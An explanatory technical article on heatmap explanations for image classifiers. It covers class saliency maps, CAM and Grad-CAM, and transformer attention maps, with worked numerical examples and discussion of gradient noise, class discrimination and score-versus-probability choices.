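# Heatmap explanations of image models: class saliency, class activation maps and attention maps

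## What a heatmap explanation is and what it is computed from

A heatmap explanation is a coloured overlay on an image that shows which parts of the image mattered for one output of a neural network. The colours represent an array with one number for each image location. Researchers use heatmaps mostly with image classifiers, which are networks that take in a photograph and return a score for every class on a fixed list. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) define an explanation as the collection of input features that contributed to a decision on a given example. Their first instance is a heatmap over the pixels.

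In a well-known example from *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) gave a photograph of a cat and a dog to VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into the thousand ImageNet classes. In the heatmap for the class "tiger cat", the red area covers the cat but not the dog, and in the heatmap for "boxer" it covers the dog instead. The class named beside a heatmap is the one somebody chose to compute it for, which need not be the network's answer. Here VGG-16 gave "boxer" a probability of 0.40, higher than the probability it gave "tiger cat".

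Methods for making these maps fall into three families, depending on whether they take values from the network at the pixels, at the feature maps of a late layer, or at the attention matrices of a transformer.

### Pixels, class scores and gradients

An image enters a network as an array of numbers. The simplest case is a greyscale image, which is a grid of values from 0 for black to 255 for white (Birchfield, 2026, in *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, therefore holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

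From these the classifier computes one class score, or logit, for each class. A final step called softmax turns the scores $S_c$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) generates artificial images that maximise a class's score before softmax rather than its probability, because an image can raise the probability of one class merely by lowering the scores of the others. For example, if the scores are 2 for boxer, 1 for tiger cat and −1 for airliner, softmax gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. If the boxer score drops to 0, the probability of tiger cat rises to 0.665, although its own score is unchanged. Grad-CAM also starts from the score before softmax.

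A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one of the values it depends on changes slightly. If raising a pixel by 0.01 raises the tiger cat score by 0.02, the gradient at that pixel is about 2. Backpropagation computes gradients with the chain rule, working back from the output layer by layer. One backward pass gives the gradient of one score with respect to every pixel and every internal value. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the network's weights, but the weights stay fixed when computing a heatmap. Class saliency maps show the size of the gradient at each pixel.

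### Feature maps

A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, because it spans all three colour channels. At each position, the layer multiplies the pixel values under the filter by those weights and adds up the products. These sums form a grid called a feature map, which has high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs in the image. A step called ReLU then usually replaces every negative value with zero.

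Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier layers, and pooling steps in between each roughly halve the height and width of the grid. VGG-16 does this four times before its last convolutional layer, so an input of 224 × 224 pixels becomes feature maps of 14 × 14 cells. Selvaraju and colleagues use the feature maps from this layer because deeper layers respond to more meaningful content, such as parts of objects, and the fully connected layers that follow lose the spatial arrangement. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM). CAM and its successor Grad-CAM both add up the late feature maps, with one weight per map for the class in question.

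### Tokens and attention weights

The vision transformer described by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch by a vector, the patch token. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into patches 16 pixels wide gives 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens. The network also has a CLS token, which corresponds to no part of the image. The network classifies the image from the final state of the CLS token, so any information it uses from the patches must first reach that token.

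Attention layers move information between tokens. In each layer, a token receives a weighted sum of vectors computed from all the tokens, including itself. The layer scores how well the token matches each of them, and softmax turns these scores into attention weights that sum to one. A skip connection then adds the token's previous vector to the weighted sum, so the token keeps its old content.

The base version of this network has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, where each head is a separate copy of the operation with its own weights. One image therefore produces 144 attention matrices, each 197 × 197. The simplest attention map is the CLS token's row from one of these matrices, with the entry for the CLS token itself removed and the remaining 196 numbers arranged in a 14 × 14 grid.

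### Sensitivity, contribution and routing

The three families produce similar-looking pictures from different quantities. A gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the score would change if a part of the image changed slightly. Contribution is how much of the actual score is due to a part of the image, compared with a stated reference. Montavon and colleagues give the example of a network that detects cars, where sensitivity is relevant to the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" and contribution to "what makes this image a car?".

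Gradients and contributions can rank the same pixels in opposite orders. Suppose the score is $S = 2d + 0.5b$, where a dark pixel has the value $d = 0.1$ and a bright pixel has the value $b = 0.8$. The gradients are 2 and 0.5, so the score is four times as sensitive to the dark pixel. For a linear score like this one, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, consider it sensible to take weight times input as the contribution. The dark pixel then contributes 0.2 and the bright pixel 0.4, which add up to the score of 0.6.

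The contributions also depend on the reference, which here is an image of zeros. With a mid-grey reference of 0.5 at both pixels, they become −0.8 for the dark pixel and 0.15 for the bright one. The choice of reference can leave an object out of the heatmap. Smilkov and colleagues describe a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If zero encodes black, multiplying by the input gives every pixel of the ball a contribution of zero.

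*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) uses a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers to show how mistaking sensitivity for contribution can mislead a reader. Changing the flower pixels in the right way would uncover more of the rooster and probably raise its score, so a sensitivity map marks the flowers, even though they aren't evidence of a rooster. The map correctly shows where changes would affect the score, but it doesn't show which pixels led the network to answer "rooster".

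CAM comes closer to measuring contribution. In the architecture that Zhou and colleagues use, the class score equals the sum of the map over all its cells, so each cell holds a share of the score. But these shares are computed at the last convolutional layer, where the value in one cell depends on a much wider area of the image than the square the cell covers when the map is laid over it. Grad-CAM computes its weights from gradients, so in most networks its maps combine sensitivity with the strength of the feature maps.

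Attention weights describe which tokens supplied the information that a token received. They are calculated without reference to a class, so the matrices for the cat-and-dog photograph would be the same whether somebody asked about the cat or the dog. Information also becomes harder to trace in later layers, because the tokens there already hold mixtures of many patches. For this reason Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, call raw attention weights unreliable as explanations. In the six-layer text model they trained, the weights above the third layer were almost uniform.

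### From raw numbers to a coloured picture

Turning any of these quantities into a picture involves several choices. Smilkov and colleagues found the step from values to colours "surprisingly nuanced", with a large effect on the impression the picture makes.

Whoever makes a heatmap has to choose which output to explain. For a classifier, this is usually the score of the top class, but the score of any class can be used. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers on CAM-style methods, lists other targets, including a box from an object detector and the similarity between an image and a text prompt.

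The next choice is how to handle positive and negative values. A gradient's sign often reflects lighting more than evidence. For example, a dark ball on a bright background gives negative gradients where a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones. Smilkov and colleagues therefore got clearer pictures from absolute values on ImageNet photographs. The sign is informative for the handwritten digits in their data, which are always white on black. Grad-CAM keeps only the positive values, on the reasoning that negative cells probably belong to other classes. The software library Captum can show all values, only positive values, only negative values or absolute values, and the same raw map can look quite different under each option.

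A few pixels often have gradients far larger than the rest. If the scale stretches to include them, the rest of the map may turn almost black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile.

Then comes rescaling. The usual formula subtracts the smallest value in the map and divides by the range, so that every map runs from 0 to 1. Consider two maps of the same photograph, one with a peak of 0.01 and one with a peak of 10:

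| Location | Weak map | Strong map | Either map after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor | 0.002 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Cat's body | 0.005 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Cat's head | 0.010 | 10 | 1 |

The values in the strong map are a thousand times those in the weak map, but the two pictures are identical because each map is coloured relative to its own highest value. A bright red patch marks where that value is, but the colour doesn't show how high it is.

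Selvaraju and colleagues altered the cat-and-dog photograph imperceptibly until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" a probability of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which puts the tiger cat score about 37 points below the airliner score. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still covered the cat. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise, which seems fair as a claim about where the cat-like features are. But a viewer who saw only the overlay could not tell that the network had given the cat almost no probability. In a separate test, the same researchers used a map's peak value, which the overlay discards, to reject predicted classes that were absent from the image.

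Maps from late layers and from attention matrices also have to be enlarged to match the image. A 14 × 14 map has 196 values, while a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels. Bilinear interpolation fills in the missing values by blending neighbouring ones, which gives a typical Grad-CAM picture its smooth contours but adds no detail finer than the original grid. When Grad-CAM failed to mark some bicycles in a segmentation experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues suspected that the grid was too coarse for such thin objects.

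The last step is to colour the map. The code in Keras' *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* multiplies the rescaled map by 255, looks up each value in a palette that runs from blue to red, and by default overlays the result on the image at a strength of 0.4. Maps with both positive and negative values need a more careful choice of scale. Zennit's *Visualizing Results*, a guide to another explanation library, gives an example with values from −0.5 to 1.0. Ordinary rescaling moves zero to 0.33, which is bluish in a blue-white-red palette, so the map looks mostly negative although its largest values are positive. Scaling symmetrically around zero keeps zero white. The meaning of red and blue can also change between maps. In the opening figure of *Grad-CAM*, red marks support for the class in the Grad-CAM panels, while blue marks it in neighbouring panels made by covering up parts of the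 image.

### Faithfulness, localisation and class-discriminative maps

Faithfulness is how well a map matches what the network used, and localisation is how well it matches the place where people have marked an object or a finding, for instance with a box. Selvaraju and colleagues remark that a fully faithful explanation might be the entire description of the model, which nobody could read, so faithfulness is a matter of degree.

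Birchfield trained a small network to tell cats from automobiles after adding a white square to the top-left corner of every automobile photograph in the training set. The network classified 98% of test images correctly when the automobiles carried the square and 63% when they did not, so it relied on the square. On the marked images, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the square every time. These maps would count as failures if localisation were scored against the outline of the car, even though they show what the network had learned to use.

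A method is class-discriminative if its map changes appropriately when a different class is chosen. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a domed building, where the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation, a modified gradient method, produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" on the same photograph. Localisation scores on ImageNet can miss this defect because most of its images contain only one class.

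In vision research, "saliency map" also means a map of the places that draw people's eyes first. Researchers build and test these maps with eye-tracking data, such as the CAT2000 dataset's gaze recordings for 4,000 images. The maps describe viewers and involve no classifier, so they cannot explain one. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM heatmaps from a network that answers questions about images with records of where people looked to answer the same questions. Over 1,374 pairs of image and question, the rank correlation was 0.136, where random maps would give zero.

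## Class saliency from the gradient at each pixel

Simonyan and colleagues introduced class saliency maps in 2013 to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the score of a chosen class. They start with a linear model, where each pixel's weight shows its influence, and then treat a deep network as approximately linear near a given image.

### Derivation

Write an image $I$ as one long list of pixel values. In a linear model, the score of class $c$ is

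$$S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$$

Each pixel has one weight in $w_c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. Raising a pixel by 0.01 changes the score by 0.01 times its weight, whatever the rest of the image looks like, so the size of the weight is a natural measure of the pixel's importance.

A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Close to a particular image $I_0$, however, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces the score with a linear function:

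$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The weights $w$ are the gradient of the score at $I_0$, so another photograph would give different weights. The linear approximation is good only for small changes. For example, if a score is the product of two pixels with values 0.2 and 0.4, the score is 0.08 and the gradient is (0.4, 0.2). If both pixels rise by 0.01, the linear function predicts a rise of 0.006, and the true rise is 0.0061. If both rise by 0.5, it predicts a rise of 0.3, but the true rise is 0.55.

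One backward pass computes $w$. A colour image has three gradients per pixel, one for each channel, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's row and column, and $k$ is the colour channel. A pixel with gradients of 0.2 for red, −0.9 for green and 0.4 for blue therefore gets a saliency of 0.9. Their network classified a photograph by combining its predictions on ten cropped and mirrored versions, so they also averaged the saliency maps from those ten versions.

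The derivation shows that a small change to a bright pixel has a large effect on the score. Simonyan and colleagues also expect such pixels to lie on the object. That is a plausible guess about how trained networks behave, but it doesn't follow from the derivation.

They mention that Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues had used a similar technique in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), which defined an "explanation vector" as the gradient of a class probability at one data point and kept the signs. In one example, a classifier separates the iris species versicolor from setosa and virginica, using the length and width of the petals and sepals of 150 flowers. Because setosa petals are smaller than versicolor petals and virginica petals are larger, the vectors for those two species point in opposite directions, which absolute values would not have shown.

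The artificial images in the 2013 paper come from a separate technique, class model visualisation, which also uses the gradient of a class score. It starts from a blank image and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase $S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$, where the second term penalises extreme pixel values. The resulting image shows what the network associates with a class, but it does not explain the prediction for any particular photograph, because the technique does not take one as input.

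### A worked example

Suppose a linear score has weights (3, −2, 0.5) and no constant term, and an image has three pixels with values (0, 1, 0.5), where 0 is black and 1 is white.

| Pixel | Weight | Value | Saliency | Contribution (weight × value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| White | −2 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Grey | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The black pixel has the highest saliency, although it adds nothing to the score relative to a black image. The white pixel comes second, although it makes the score negative. The grey pixel is the only one that raises the score, but it has the lowest saliency.

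The contributions add up to the score of −1.75. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, call this property completeness, meaning that the values given to the features should sum to the output, or to its difference from the output for a reference image. The saliencies sum to 5.5 instead, so a saliency map does not divide the score among the pixels, even in a linear model, where the gradient is exact. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution depends on choices such as a reference or a perturbation, and that anyone who publishes a heatmap should state them.

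### Finding objects with saliency maps in 2013

Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps in the localisation task of ILSVRC-2013, an annual competition on ImageNet photographs. Entrants had to name the object and draw a box around it. The network was trained on 1.2 million images with class labels but no boxes.

A saliency map often covers only the most distinctive part of an object, so the researchers used colour to find the rest. They assumed that pixels above the 95% quantile of saliency were object and those below the 30% quantile were background, and built a colour model from each group. The GraphCut algorithm then assigned every pixel to object or background by its colour, and they drew the bounding box around the largest connected object region. They repeated this for each of the network's five most probable classes.

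The top-5 error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on boxes. Their own entry of the year before, which also trained on boxes but used older methods, had an error of 50.0% on the same data. This was good evidence that gradients carry information about where objects are, but weaker evidence about the maps themselves, because the segmentation by colour also contributed to the result.

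### Score or probability

Simonyan and colleagues differentiate the class score rather than the probability. They give their reason only for the synthetic images, where an optimiser could raise a probability by suppressing other classes. The same reasoning carries over to the maps. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the gradient of a probability with respect to a pixel $x$, which in the notation used here is

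$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x} \right)$$

The softmax probability of a class depends on the scores of all classes, so a pixel can be bright in the probability map for "tiger cat" only because it affects the score for "boxer". The gradient of the "tiger cat" score involves only that class.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, object that a single score has no meaning on its own. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same function of the image, $g(I)$, to every score doesn't change any probability for any image. But it changes the gradient of each score by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything.

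To see this in numbers, give the three-pixel image two classes. The cat score has the weights (3, −2, 0.5) as before, and the dog score has the weights (1, −3, 0.5). The scores are −1.75 and −2.75, which gives the cat a probability of 0.731. Now add ten times the third pixel to both scores, or instead subtract the original cat score from both:

| Network | Cat score | Dog score | Probability of cat | Saliency for cat |
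|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.75 | −2.75 | 0.731 | 3, 2, 0.5 |
| Ten times the third pixel added to both | 3.25 | 2.25 | 0.731 | 3, 2, 10.5 |
| Original cat score subtracted from both | 0 | −1 | 0.731 | 0, 0, 0 |

All three networks give the same probabilities for every image. In the second network, the third pixel moves from last place to first. In the last, the cat score is always zero, so the map is blank.

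In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), Lerma and Lucas carried out this manipulation on VGG19, a classifier trained on ImageNet. They increased every class score by ten times the summed activations in the top-left cell of the network's last pooling layer. They used Grad-CAM rather than pixel gradients, but the algebra is the same. The heatmap for "soccer ball" moved from the ball to the top-left corner of the photograph, and so did the heatmap for "maze". Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

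Probably no one would add such a term except to deceive, but training would not remove it. The usual loss depends only on the probabilities, so its gradient with respect to a term that all scores share is zero. Incidental details of training therefore determine how much of an ordinary network's score gradient comes from a shared term. Whether this matters depends on what counts as the network's output. If the output is the scores, the three networks in the table are different functions and should have different maps. Lerma and Lucas argue that the output is the probabilities, because training compares those with the correct answers.

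Srinivas and Fleuret also asked why score gradients look meaningful if training constrains them so little. They suggest that a class score acts as an unnormalised log-density, a measure of how typical the image is of its class. The gradient then shows which small changes would make the image more typical. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term that either strengthened or weakened the match between this implied density and the real images. They replaced the pixels with the lowest saliency with the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy fell. Maps from the network with the strengthened match identified unimportant pixels best, and maps from the one with the weakened match did worst. Gradients from the network with the strengthened match even identified the unimportant pixels of a network trained without the extra term better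 than that network's own gradients did.

The result fits the hypothesis but doesn't confirm it, because networks trained only to have small gradients did about as well. Their training didn't involve a density, so smoothness may be the cause. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that practitioners should avoid explanations based on score gradients where they can.

#### What the alternatives repair and cost

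Differentiating the probability avoids the problem of the shared term. In the two-class example, the gradient of the cat's probability is (0.393, 0.197, 0) for all three networks. The third pixel correctly gets zero because it changes both scores equally and so cannot affect the choice between them.

However, the gradient of the probability shrinks as the network becomes more certain. With two classes, it equals the difference between the two score gradients multiplied by $P(1-P)$. That factor is 0.197 here, but it falls to 0.00005 if the cat score leads by 10 instead of 1. Rescaling the colours hides the shrinkage, but small irregularities in the network can then dominate the remaining gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret raise this problem for gradients of the loss, which also approach zero for confident predictions.

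Lerma and Lucas suggest the logarithm of the probability as a third option, but in their trials with Grad-CAM the maps barely differed from those based on the probability. For a single gradient, the two maps are identical after rescaling, because the gradient of $P_c$ is the gradient of $\log P_c$ multiplied by $P_c$, which is the same number at every pixel.

A difference of scores, such as cat minus dog, also cancels any shared term. Its gradient in the example is (2, 1, 0), and it doesn't shrink when the network is certain. But somebody has to choose the rival class, and the map then explains only why the network chose cat rather than dog. Fur and four legs may drop out of such a map, even though they may be why the network did not answer "airliner". A probability map doesn't require anyone to choose a rival. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves for Grad-CAM that a probability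 map is a sum of differences between the chosen class's map and every other class's map, weighted by the probabilities. The formula from Lerma and Lucas gives the same result for pixel gradients.

Practitioners have not settled on one option. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that neither scores nor probabilities were consistently better for gradient methods, although scores gave better localisation. For a confident prediction, the gradient of the difference between the top two scores seems the safest choice, provided the caption names both classes.

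### Why the maps look noisy

Saliency maps of photographs usually show scattered bright dots that are only roughly concentrated on the object. Smilkov and colleagues traced part of this to gradients that change abruptly between nearly identical images. They changed a photograph in small steps into a version with faint random noise and recorded the gradient at one pixel at each step. The first and last images looked the same to a person, and the network classified every image correctly, but the gradient at that pixel still varied by a large fraction of the map's highest value.

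The swings come from the ReLUs. A ReLU has a slope of one for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. As long as no ReLU switches between the two, the score is a linear function of the pixels and the gradient is constant, but the gradient jumps when one switches. A deep network has so many ReLUs that a tiny change to the image can switch some of them.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, analysed how this grows with depth. The gradient is a sum over all the paths from an input to the output, and a path counts only if every neuron on it is active. They assume that any one input activates half the neurons in a layer and that two different inputs share a quarter. Of the paths that are active for one input, half therefore survive at each layer for the other. After $L$ layers the correlation between the two gradients is

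$$\frac{1}{2^L}$$

With ten layers the correlation is about 0.001. In a small test network with a single number as input, the gradient plotted against the input looked like a random walk with one hidden layer and like white noise with 24. Skip connections make the correlation fall much more slowly. With batch normalisation, a common rescaling step, it falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. In theory, the correlation for a network of 100 layers with skip connections is between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on how strongly each layer's output is scaled down.

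These results hold for untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. The formula also compares unrelated inputs, which share fewer active neurons than two near-identical photographs do. It explains why deep ReLU networks are prone to unstable gradients, but the evidence that trained image classifiers have them comes from measurements like those of Smilkov and colleagues. The link to dots within a single map is also an inference. If the gradient at each pixel varies largely independently of the others, neighbouring pixels are unlikely to match.

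Some of the pattern comes from the architecture. Many networks shrink their feature maps by moving a filter two cells at a time. A 3×3 filter then covers some cells once, some twice and some four times, so the backward pass adds up more terms for some cells than for others. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) describes the resulting checkerboard pattern in gradients at hidden layers and reduces it by changing the backward pass.

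Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, propose another cause: networks pass irrelevant features forward instead of filtering them out. They replaced the top-left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a patch of random pixels. The patch carried no information about the class, and test accuracy barely changed, but the trained network's saliency maps were still not zero on the patch. The experiment shows that a pixel can be bright without carrying any evidence about the class. Kim and colleagues go too far in calling such maps untruthful, because a nonzero gradient correctly indicates that changing the patch would change the score.

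Training can also change how noisy the maps are. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compares versions of ResNet50, a 50-layer network with skip connections. Ordinary training gave noisy maps, while adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to cause errors, gave maps with only a few bright pixels. An adversary that can change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ can move a linear score by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. For the weights (3, −2, 0.5) and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 0.055. Training against such an adversary therefore penalises this sum, and penalties of that form are known to push many values to near zero, which explains why so few pixels are bright.

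So the noise comes at least partly from the network, not just from how the map is drawn. It is still an open question whether the noise corresponds to features the network uses, as *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) acknowledges. The next section covers SmoothGrad and other methods that try to remove it.

### Why maps for different classes look alike

The scores of a thousand classes pass through the same layers and separate only at the last one. If $h_j$ is the value of feature $j$ just before the final layer and $v_{cj}$ is its weight for class $c$, the gradient at a pixel is

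$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} = \sum_j v_{cj} \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x}$$

Only the weights $v_{cj}$ depend on the class. Suppose two features have gradients of 5 and 4 at one pixel and 0.1 and 0.2 at another. A class with weights (1, 0.5) gives the pixels saliencies of 7 and 0.2. A class with weights (−0.5, 1) gives them 1.5 and 0.15. The first pixel is much brighter in both maps because both features are more sensitive to it.

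Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, found that features become less class-specific in layers closer to the input, where class saliency is computed. They also compared the maps for the most and least probable classes, using VGG-16 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When they kept the signs and summed the gradients over channels, the two maps were negatively correlated, so pixels that raised one score tended to lower the other. Taking absolute values discards this difference in sign, so gradients of (3, −2, 0.5) and (−3, 2, −0.5) give the same saliency map.

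Switching to probabilities doesn't help if the signs are still dropped. With two classes, the probabilities sum to one, so the gradient for "dog" is the negative of the gradient for "cat", and the two saliency maps are identical without signs. Keeping the signs makes the contrast visible. The replication study *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) computed signed maps for the two most probable classes with Grad-CAM and two related methods. Maps based on the scores differed mostly in intensity, while maps based on the probabilities were almost complementary. *CASE* (2025) takes a similar approach for feature maps. It removes the part of a class's gradient that is shared with the classes the network most often confuses with it.

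### What a saliency map says about one prediction

A value of 2 at one pixel in the map for "tiger cat" means that a small change to that pixel's most sensitive colour channel, with everything else fixed, would change the tiger cat score by about twice as much. The map doesn't show whether the score would go up or down, or whether the other class scores would also change and leave the tiger cat probability the same.

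The map's values also can't be added up to give the effect of changing a whole region. Two neighbouring pixels with gradients of 2 and −2 are equally bright in the map. Brightening both pixels by 0.01 leaves the score unchanged, but brightening the first and darkening the second by that amount changes it by 0.04. A bright patch in the map can therefore mean that the score depends on contrast within that part of the image, for instance at an edge, and hardly at all on how light or dark that part is overall.

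The class score is sensitive to a bright pixel, and in that sense Birchfield can fairly describe the pixel as one the network is "looking at". But a bright pixel did not necessarily count in favour of the class, as the black pixel in the worked example shows, so the description can mislead readers.

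## Changes to the gradient that reduce noise and saturation

Plain gradient maps are noisy, and they miss pixels that the prediction depends on if the class score has levelled off there, a problem known as saturation. Some methods try to improve the maps by changing how the backward pass treats ReLUs. Others keep the true gradient and multiply it by the image or average it over many images.

### Three backward rules for a ReLU

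In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used DeconvNet to find which patterns excite a given feature map. They kept one activation in a layer, set the others to zero, and sent that value back to the pixels by reversing each step of the network. Unpooling returned each value to the position where max pooling had found the maximum, a ReLU removed negative values, and transposed filters spread the result over the layer below. The resulting images showed flaws in the early layers of a leading network. They replaced its 11 × 11 filters with 7 × 7 filters and moved them two pixels at a time instead of four, which also improved accuracy.

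Simonyan and colleagues showed that DeconvNet is the same as backpropagation except at the ReLUs. Let $z$ be the input to a ReLU in the forward pass and $R$ the signal that reaches it from the layer above in the backward pass. The plain gradient passes $R$ on if $z$ is positive, and DeconvNet passes it on if $R$ is positive. Guided backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced, requires both:

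$$\underbrace{R\cdot\mathbf{1}[z>0]}_{\text{plain gradient}}\qquad \underbrace{R\cdot\mathbf{1}[R>0]}_{\text{DeconvNet}}\qquad \underbrace{R\cdot\mathbf{1}[z>0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[R>0]}_{\text{guided backpropagation}}$$

The new rule was meant for a network without max pooling, where DeconvNet gave no recognisable pictures for the higher layers. For a single ReLU, the rules give these results:

| Input $z$ | Signal $R$ | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
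|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When $z$ is 2 and $R$ is −3, the unit is active and lowers the class score. Only the plain gradient keeps this negative signal, so DeconvNet and guided backpropagation can fail to highlight inputs that count against a class, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. When $z$ is −1 and $R$ is 3, DeconvNet passes the signal through even though the unit is inactive and a small change to its input would not affect the score.

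RectGrad, a later rule from Kim and colleagues, is stricter. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the signal $R$ passes back through a unit only if the unit's activation multiplied by $R$ exceeds a threshold, set at a chosen percentile of those products in the layer. With a threshold of zero, the rule is the same as guided backpropagation.

### Why the modified rules partly redraw the image

Guided backpropagation produces crisp outlines where the plain gradient produces scattered dots, but its maps hardly change with the class. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) showed that both effects occur because the method partly reconstructs the input image.

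A small convolutional network with random weights has learned nothing about any class. With enough filters, its guided backpropagation map still approximates the input image, whichever class is chosen. The plain gradient and DeconvNet give random noise for the same network.

An example with a two-pixel patch shows why. The patch is (1, 0), and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter feeds two units, one with a weight of +1 for the class and one with a weight of −1. The patch activates only the units fed by the first two filters.

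- For the plain gradient, the +1 and −1 units cancel, which gives (0, 0).
- Guided backpropagation keeps only the active units with positive weights, which gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0). This is the patch again, twice as bright.
- DeconvNet keeps all four units with positive weights, including the inactive ones, and their filters sum to (0, 0).

Swapping the +1 and −1 weights, as might happen for another class, doesn't change any of the three results. With random weights, the cancellation is incomplete, so the plain gradient and DeconvNet produce noise instead of zeros.

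Max pooling makes DeconvNet behave like guided backpropagation, because it sends the signal back only to the position with the highest value, which usually belongs to an active unit. Small filters also help make the picture clear, since it takes fewer of them to reconstruct a small patch. In experiments with random networks, Nie and colleagues got a clearer picture from 64 convolutional filters than from 70,000 units each connected to the whole image.

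In a trained network the reconstruction is only partial. The early filters respond mostly to edges, so patches without edges drop out, leaving something like a clean line drawing. In VGG-16, the weights leading into different units of the first fully connected layer have almost the same distribution. Nie and colleagues infer that each unit produces nearly the same picture, so the choice of class makes little difference. This inference is an approximation based on one network, but their experiments support it. When they altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a fur hat, the plain gradient map changed greatly, while the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same.

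Nie and colleagues also compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The plain gradient maps differed much more between classes than the other maps did, which they take as a sign that plain gradients highlight pixels relevant to the class. But the difference was also large in a VGG-16 with random weights, where the maps are noise, so a large difference doesn't show that a map is informative. The small difference for guided backpropagation is stronger evidence against that method, because a map that barely depends on the class can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

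None of this is a problem for DeconvNet's original use, because Zeiler and Fergus wanted to see the part of an image that excited a feature map and expected the result to resemble a piece of that image. It becomes a problem when someone reads the picture as the evidence for a class. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, so its fine detail comes from the same reconstruction.

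### Gradient times input and saturation

Multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value turns sensitivity into an estimate of contribution:

$$A_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear score. The maps look sharper than plain gradient maps, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself, since an edge in the image can produce an edge in the product even if the gradient has none.

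For a nonlinear score the estimate can be badly wrong. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose score stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1:

$$S(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1)$$

At (1, 1) the score is 1, and a small change to either input doesn't change it. The gradient is therefore (0, 0), and so is gradient times input, although the score would fall to 0 if both inputs were removed. Removing one input at a time doesn't reveal their effect either, because the remaining input keeps the score at 1.

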